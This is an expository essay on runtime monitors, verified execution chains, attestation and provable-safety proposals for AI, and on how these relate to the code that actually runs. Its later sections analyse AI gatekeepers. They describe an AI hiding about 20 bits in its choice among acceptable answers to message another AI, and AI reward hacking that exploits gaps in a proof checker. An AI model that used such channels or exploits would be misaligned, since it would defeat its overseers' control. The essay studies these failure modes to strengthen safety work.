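- A model monitor checks whether successive sensor readings fit the physics. If the car keeps its speed for 0.1 seconds, the obstacle should be 2 metres closer.
- A prediction monitor checks whether an action would still be safe if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

The controller monitor needs only the controller's inputs and outputs. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) points out that engineers can therefore use it on a controller whose workings they can't inspect, and some proposals for safe AI rely on monitoring for the same reason.

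### When the road is wet

If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the monitor still orders full braking at 41 metres. After 0.1 seconds, the model monitor can detect that the car has slowed by 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.5. That is already too late to prevent a collision, because the car needs 50 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 8.5 metres per second (31 km/h).

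A prediction monitor that allowed for brakes this weak would have stepped in at 52 metres, but it would also make the car brake earlier on dry roads. Mitsch and Platzer state that guarantees are impossible without some limit on how far reality can depart from the model. If the brakes might fail completely, for example, no distance is safe.

The car's grip on the wet road is also a hidden variable, because the car can't measure it until it brakes. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can't measure everything. Such a monitor can check whether any permitted values of the hidden variables would explain the readings. For instance, if the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 metre, the car should brake when the reading falls below 43. But if the sensor is always wrong by the same 3 metres, its readings are still consistent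 with each other, and the monitor can't detect the error because it has nothing else to compare them with.

Monitors can also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proves that a bouncing ball never rises above the height it fell from, using a model in which bounces lose no energy. A real ball bounces lower each time, which is safe but violates the monitor's conditions. A violation means the theorem no longer applies to that run, whether or not the system is in danger.

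### VeriPhy

The 42-metre rule is about real numbers, and somebody still has to turn it into a program that uses machine arithmetic. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of tools that carries the proof down to machine code:

1. KeYmaera X proves the model safe and produces the monitors. The fallback comes from the verified controller, which for a robot might simply stop.
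2. A proof in Isabelle justifies replacing each real number with a range of 32-bit integers that is certain to contain it. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If d is somewhere between 41.9 and 42.1 metres, the program can't tell whether the car has enough room, so it brakes.
3. A CakeML program runs the checks in a loop. The team proved in HOL4 that this program does what the earlier steps require, and CakeML's verified compiler turns it into ARM or x64 machine code.

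The team tested the result on a small robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a control cycle of up to 0.22 seconds. The robot can travel 5.5 centimetres in one cycle, so the monitor lets it drive only if the obstacle is at least that far away. When the team used a faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle, the monitor overrode it, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres short of the obstacle.

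The theorem depends on six foreign functions, which read the sensors, run the untrusted controller, operate the motors and so on. It assumes the sensor readings are exact, but the robot's distance sensor could be wrong by 3 centimetres, more than half of the 5.5 centimetres, so the team added a safety margin. The readings also passed through an unproved Python driver. VeriPhy still depends on code of this kind, which is where verified distributed systems had most of their bugs.

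Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory. If the physical surroundings violate the model, the verified program leaves its loop and returns control to unproved, best-effort code. They therefore guarantee a safe response to a bad controller, but not when the physical assumptions are false.

### Simplex

VeriPhy uses a form of the Simplex architecture, which has a main controller that performs well but may be unsafe, a simple backup that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. The backup only has to keep the system safe, so it can perform much worse than the main controller and be small enough to verify.

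Simplex protects against faults that ordinary redundancy doesn't. Three copies of the same neural network will usually make the same mistake at the same time, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends components that work differently from each other. Platzer explains that ModelPlex extends Simplex by providing proofs for its monitors and by checking the physical surroundings as well as the controller.

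*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies this combination to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. The paper also proves liveness, meaning that some control strategy gets the vehicle to its target.

A backup controller doesn't make a system safe by itself. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what engineers still have to show, including that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the backup can keep the system safe. They also have to analyse any sensors, power supplies, processors and memory that the main and backup controllers share. If both controllers read the same broken distance sensor, switching to the backup won't correct the faulty readings.

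Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a car usually can. An authorization service could deny every doubtful request, but in a hospital this might keep a doctor from a patient's records. The monitor is also a program, so if engineers write it in ordinary C and compile it with GCC, both the monitor and GCC join the TCB.

### Is this the binary that was proved?

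A proof doesn't help a customer whose machine runs a different program. This can easily happen by accident, for example when someone compiles seL4 for a board that has no listed binary proof.

The simplest identity check uses a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. With a good hash function, nobody can find two files that produce the same number. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and the customer's device recomputes the hash and checks the signature. A match shows that someone with the key signed exactly these bytes. But if an attacker controls the publisher's build server, the publisher may sign the attacker's binary.

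Reproducible builds reduce this risk. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets the same bytes. Developers have to specify the exact version of every tool and keep dates and folder names out of the output. Outsiders can then rebuild the program and compare hashes, which would reveal tampering on a single build server. A compiler bug would escape this check because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same faulty bytes. Thompson's attack would also escape it, unless somebody compiles with a second, independent compiler, as Wheeler's test requires.

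Reproducing a binary doesn't show which parts of it have proofs. A reproducible build of libcrux would still have included modules whose proofs F* had skipped. For CakeML programs compiled inside HOL4, the binary is linked much more closely to the proof because the theorem specifies the exact bytes, so anyone can hash those bytes and compare the result with the hash of the file on their machine.

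Hardware attestation lets someone check which software a distant machine has loaded. A typical design uses a security chip that holds a secret key:

1. When the machine starts, a small built-in program hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on.
2. The chip combines each new hash with the value already in one of its registers and stores the result. Software can add to this record but can't erase it without restarting the machine.
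3. The person checking sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the value in the register.
4. The person checks the signature and compares the value with the one that the approved software would produce.

The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer. If the chip and the built-in program work properly, a correct answer proves that the machine has loaded the approved software, in the expected order, since it last started.

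A matching measurement doesn't prove that the software is correct. A server running Verdi with all the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found would pass the check. Nor does a match prove that the software is still unmodified. If a server loaded the version of Lean's runtime with the buffer overflow, and an attacker then used a malicious file to corrupt its memory, the register's value wouldn't change, because the chip recorded the program when it loaded. Measuring the program again while it runs can catch some changes, but an attacker may act between two measurements.

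The software that carries out attestation also needs checking. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) presents Rocq proofs about a compiler and virtual machine for Copland, a language for describing attestation procedures. The proofs treat external input and output components as axioms. The researchers planned to run the system on CakeML and seL4, but the version they had demonstrated in a drone's flight-control system was unverified.

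## What provable-safety proposals for AI assume about execution

Some AI researchers want to use machine-checked proofs, monitors and tamper-resistant hardware to control AI systems that may become more capable than the people who run them. They argue that testing can't establish that such a system is safe, because the system might find cases nobody tested, but that no AI, however intelligent, can do something impossible. However, a proof rules out an action only in a logical model of the machine, so the argument depends on how closely the real machine follows that model.

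### Three proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is that powerful computers should run only proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a proof that running it will meet a specification, and the computer checks that proof before running the code. A graphics processor built this way would not run a program without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would not fill an order without one.

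In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, AI systems would write the code and the proofs, because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. People would keep control of the specification, and no AI would write the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed code would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn a skill, and other AI tools would then rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code.

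*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. A reliable upper limit on the probability of harm also counts as a guarantee.

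The third proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a component that verifies each output before it takes effect.

Ammann describes two changes to the programme in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). First, ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof, because AI had improved faster than it expected. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Second, the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, because international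 agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time.

It is starting with cybersecurity, where AI is making attackers more capable and results come quickly. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires.

There was also a precedent in HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Because the testers attacked real machines, this is better evidence about execution than a proof alone, but it covers only the attacks they tried. Proofs on that scale also took so much work that few projects could attempt them, though Ammann expects AI to change that.

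### The argument in five premises

The proposals share an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The specification rules out the harms that people want to prevent.
2. The world model includes every effect that matters to the specification.
3. The proof that the modelled system meets the specification is valid.
4. The deployed system refines the modelled one.
5. The world model stays accurate, and the system keeps refining its model, for as long as it operates.

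If all five premises are true, the deployed system will not cause those harms.

The specification is hard to write because words like "harm" are vague. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. The world model often has to include people, whom nobody can predict in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the modelled people do anything within some set of behaviours and proving the system safe for every behaviour in that set.

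In DNA synthesis, the difficulty of proving safety depends heavily on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine an AI that makes only designs it can prove safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular Python testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more modest example, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It could check each order against a list without a model of the human body, though somebody would have to write the list.

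The validity of the proof is the easiest premise to defend, because proof checkers can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one written in 300 lines of Python. But anyone who relies on it also relies on the Python interpreter, the operating system and the processor. Running several independent checkers on different machines makes a shared mistake unlikely.

That leaves the two premises about execution, for which the proposals offer different things:

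| Proposal | To make the deployed system match its model | To keep it matching |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | hardware with its own proofs, which runs only code with a checked proof | sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | a hierarchy of verified parts, starting with sensors, memory and processors | monitors of the world model's assumptions, backup systems, approvals that expire |
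| Ammann | code verified against models of the hardware, and evidence that a proof concerns this particular system | monitors, and backup controllers verified together with the main one |

### Can a proof be about a physical machine?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification is impossible in principle. As Paulson (2025) summarises the argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, a program is not a mathematical object, because it sits in the memory of a real computer, so verification makes a "category error" by confusing mathematical knowledge with knowledge of the physical world. If he were right, no one could prove that a deployed system refines its model.

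Computer scientists objected strongly. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, complained that he had misrepresented the field, whose purpose was never to give an absolute guarantee. *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system safety mailing list, offers a short refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the program stops or it doesn't", any program on any hardware meets it, and the proof takes one step.

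Ladkin's example refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but only with a specification that no machine could violate. Fetzer was right that once a specification excludes something a machine could physically do, logic alone can't show that the machine won't do it. Verification can still be worthwhile, because tests and measurements can support what a proof assumes about the machine, as Murray and van Oorschot argue.

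The same distinction limits one of Tegmark and Omohundro's main arguments. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find a way to do it.

Provable-safety proposals are right that a completely described finite system either can reach an unsafe state or can be proved safe. Showing this doesn't require Gödel. In principle, one could examine every state the system can reach, and if none were unsafe, that examination would be a proof of safety. But the proof would apply only to the system as described. A rough description may allow an unsafe state that the real chip never enters, in which case a missing proof doesn't indicate a real danger. A description can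 also omit an unsafe state that the chip does enter, in which case an attack such as Rowhammer works despite the proof.

### Extending the proof into the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to counter attacks like Rowhammer by extending the chain of proofs down to the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both of them, acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. They describe a foundation of simple components, such as sensors, memory devices and processors. Each component would have a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification, and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these components into larger systems and combine their proofs too.

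Logically, this is refinement with physics as the lowest layer. Dalrymple and colleagues call a model a sound abstraction of a physical system if the model allows everything the system can do. The usual model of memory would have to be proved sound from the physics of stored charge, and that proof would fail for chips vulnerable to Rowhammer. The designers would then have to change the chip or revise the model to include a limit on memory accesses.

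No existing chain of proofs reaches the charges and voltages in a chip. The proofs for CakeML's Silver processor and the MIT light switch stop at a digital circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro list the missing pieces among their challenge problems, including a practical formalism for hardware and a way to limit the error made when treating a physical device as a computation.

Supporters can reply that physicists already understand ordinary matter well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation required. But engineers don't derive a memory chip's behaviour from fundamental theory. They use approximations suited to the device and check them by measurement, so a useful proof would probably have to start from those approximations. Such a proof looks more feasible for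 a memory cell, which has a simple job, than for the chemistry inside a DNA synthesiser.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would be about a design. Manufactured chips vary, and an attacker could alter one before delivery. Ammann makes the more general point that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it "actually pertains to the system in question". For example, if a company publishes a proof about its chatbot, a customer who receives text over the internet can't see which program wrote it.

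Signatures and attestation can connect the proof to the software a machine has loaded, but they can't show that the machine's circuits match the verified design. Inspecting the circuits would require access to designs that companies want to keep secret, and wider access could help attackers. Ammann suggests building on zero-knowledge proofs (which convince someone of a fact without revealing the information behind it), confidential computing (where hardware shields a computation from the machine's owner) and supply-chain security. She says adapting them will take further work, so this remains a research goal.

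Even an honest seller can mistakenly present code as verified. Cryspen's status table listed a libcrux module as verified when its default build had skipped the proofs.

### Keeping the premises true during operation

The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, so a monitor checks whether the model still is. If it turns out to be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup system to bring the AI to a safe state. In their example of a self-driving car, just switching off the controller while the car is moving would be dangerous. The backup has its own, smaller specification and makes weaker assumptions about the road. Weaker assumptions matter because the backup is useful only if its assumptions still hold when the main system's have failed.

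These proposals mostly monitor the environment. Ammann describes checking whether new observations fit the environment's mathematical model. This check would detect a flipped bit in the controller's memory only if the controller began to behave strangely. It would not detect a secret leaking through the processor's cache, because nothing outside the computer would look different. Such monitors therefore test the world model much better than they test refinement.

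Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or stop. They give a simple formula to show why time matters. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The specification should then hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a controller that acts ten times a second, with ε at one in a million, the formula gives 96% over an hour (36,000 steps) and 42% over a day (864,000 steps). To get 99.9% over an hour, ε would have to be below about 3 in 100 million. These figures are only lower limits, since most errors in a model do no harm.

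Estimating ε is harder, because it includes the probability of errors nobody has thought of, which engineers can't measure the way they measure how often cosmic rays flip bits in a memory chip. If there is an attacker, ε may not be a useful probability at all, because someone who knows an input that makes the processor depart from its model can use it at the first step. A short approval period won't prevent that, though it does limit how long an undetected fault can last.

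Tegmark and Omohundro propose detecting physical attacks with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys (zeroisation). They note that an attacker could trigger this deliberately to disable the device, and that enough energy can destroy any hardware, so the overall system must survive the loss of some devices. They would ideally have a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. Such a proof needs a complete list of possible attacks, and if the list is incomplete, the proof rests on another wrong model.

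Hatfield-Dodds objects that this kind of reasoning only replaces the problem of showing that an AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what might go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

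Proving a program safe against a model of its environment moves the problem from the program to the model, which helps if the model is easier to get right. For software it often is, since thousands of programs can share one model of an ARM processor and many people can test it. But nobody knows how to write an accurate model of how people respond to a chatbot, or how to check one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I don't think this follows.

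A safety proof has to cover every plan an attacker might try, but the attacker needs only one plan that works and can ignore everything that doesn't affect that plan.

### Three things a proof can be about

"Provably safe AI" can mean proofs about ordinary software that an AI wrote, about a gatekeeper, or about a neural network itself. The gap between the verified model and the code that executes is different in each case.

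Verified software written by an AI has the same gap as any other verified program, because compilers, runtimes, shims and processors can all depart from the model. The same remedies apply. ARIA's firewall would be an example of such software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports this work but denies that it replaces work on AI safety, because the world will still contain capable AI systems that aren't verified software. For example, a correct firewall blocks forbidden connections but doesn't limit what an AI does through permitted ones.

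Rewriting a network as code would turn a proof about AI into a proof about software. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small experiment in which he and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same job. They then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm correctly adds any two numbers. The theorem covers the rewritten program but not the network, which could still make mistakes on untested numbers. The proof therefore helps only if engineers deploy the program instead of the network and the Python code matches its Dafny version.

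Tegmark and Omohundro expect to lose little by replacing neural networks with ordinary code. They think a network's strength lies in how it learns, and that ordinary code can run what it has learned just as efficiently. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Binary addition can't settle the question, because people already knew how to program it.

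A gatekeeper avoids the need to understand the network. Dalrymple and colleagues require nothing of the AI behind it, which can be as large and obscure as its developers like. Only the gatekeeper has to refine its model, and it can be small. But three further conditions have to hold:

- Everything the AI does to the outside world must pass through the gatekeeper.
- The AI must not be able to change the gatekeeper's code or memory.
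- What runs must be exactly what the gatekeeper checked.

The last condition is easy to miss because a gatekeeper that checks a Lean proof and then compiles the same file may run a code-generation override that the proof doesn't cover. Requiring a proof about the final machine code, as OSS-Verify does, would prevent this.

The AI's choice between acceptable answers can also carry information. If about a million delivery schedules all meet the specification, the AI can encode roughly 20 bits in its choice (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). It could use those bits to pass a message to another AI, and the gatekeeper would approve any schedule it chose. A correct refinement can leak a secret in the same way. One defence is to require a proof that only one answer meets the specification. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit, provided its response time reveals nothing.

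The gap between proof and execution is widest for proofs about the network itself. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for current verification tools, and says that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes a proof's conclusions irrelevant. Murray's certificates, which account for rounding, show that this criticism is too strong for small networks, but it still applies to language models.

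The criticism barely affects the proposals, because none of them depends on verifying a large language model. Ammann does want to verify smaller networks, such as one that controls a power grid. She favours using a neural certificate, a second function, learned by an AI, whose existence implies that the controller is safe. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the function's value falls at every step, the system settles down.

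Rounding can also invalidate such a certificate when the controller runs. Suppose the exact controller lowers the function by at least m at every step, but rounding in the deployed controller can raise its value by up to r. The function still falls in the deployed system if m > r. If the checker ignores rounding and accepts any fall, however small, a certificate that is valid for the exact controller could be false for the deployed one.

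### When an AI writes both the code and the proof

Having AI write proofs makes it possible to prove far more. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon prove properties of programs much faster than people could, and Claude agents have since proved facts about binaries from more than a hundred libraries. The AI need not be reliable, because a small, independent checker examines the finished proof (MIT lecture notes, 2026).

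AI systems sometimes "reward hack" in training, scoring well without doing the intended task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but fails on everything else. Dalrymple also argues, in ARIA's interview, that this is much harder with a proof checker, because a proof has to cover every case.

Harder doesn't mean impossible. Suppose each attempt has probability h of being a genuine solution and probability e of being a wrong one that the checker accepts, perhaps because of a gap between the model and the real machine. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

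e / (h + e).

Suppose e is one in a million. If one attempt in a hundred is genuine, only about one accepted solution in 10,000 is wrong. If the task is so hard that one attempt in ten million is genuine, the share rises to 91%. If the task is impossible, every accepted solution is wrong. So a flaw that hardly matters for routine work can account for most of the accepted solutions when an AI makes millions of attempts at something very hard. Training can make this worse, because rewarding accepted solutions also rewards exploiting the flaw, which increases e.

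This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. Similarly, it places unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious category, regardless of intent. For those, it recommends using comparator to check the proof with several independent kernels.

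Even then, trusting the proof still means assuming that Lean's logic is consistent, that comparator and its sandbox work properly, that no bug affects all the kernels at once, and that the theorem statement is the right one. None of these assumptions concerns how the AI's program runs, which needs separate evidence.

Researchers can study these problems on a small scale with compilers. One proposal would let an AI improve a compiler repeatedly, but only if it proves each new version correct. Suppose the current binary compiles every program correctly. If the source code of the next version has a correctness proof, compiling that source produces another correct binary. By induction, every later version is correct too, even if no one understands how it works.

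The first binary must be correct, so Thompson's attack would defeat the scheme, and CakeML's method of computing the binary inside HOL4 would help. The induction also guarantees only the properties the theorem covers. If the theorem omits timing, each new version can leak a little more through timing while every proof still succeeds. A compiler that serves many customers could even use one customer's confidential code to choose between correct outputs for another. To prevent this, the theorem could require the compiler to make such choices using only public information, much as Conoly and colleagues did for leakage.

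Errors in the processor model are harder to guard against. CompCert's model of some processors wrongly treated a register as free, and an AI looking for faster code would have a reason to use it. The compiled programs could then fail even though the proof would succeed. Running each new version on real processors would probably expose a mistake this crude, but could miss one that affects only rare inputs.
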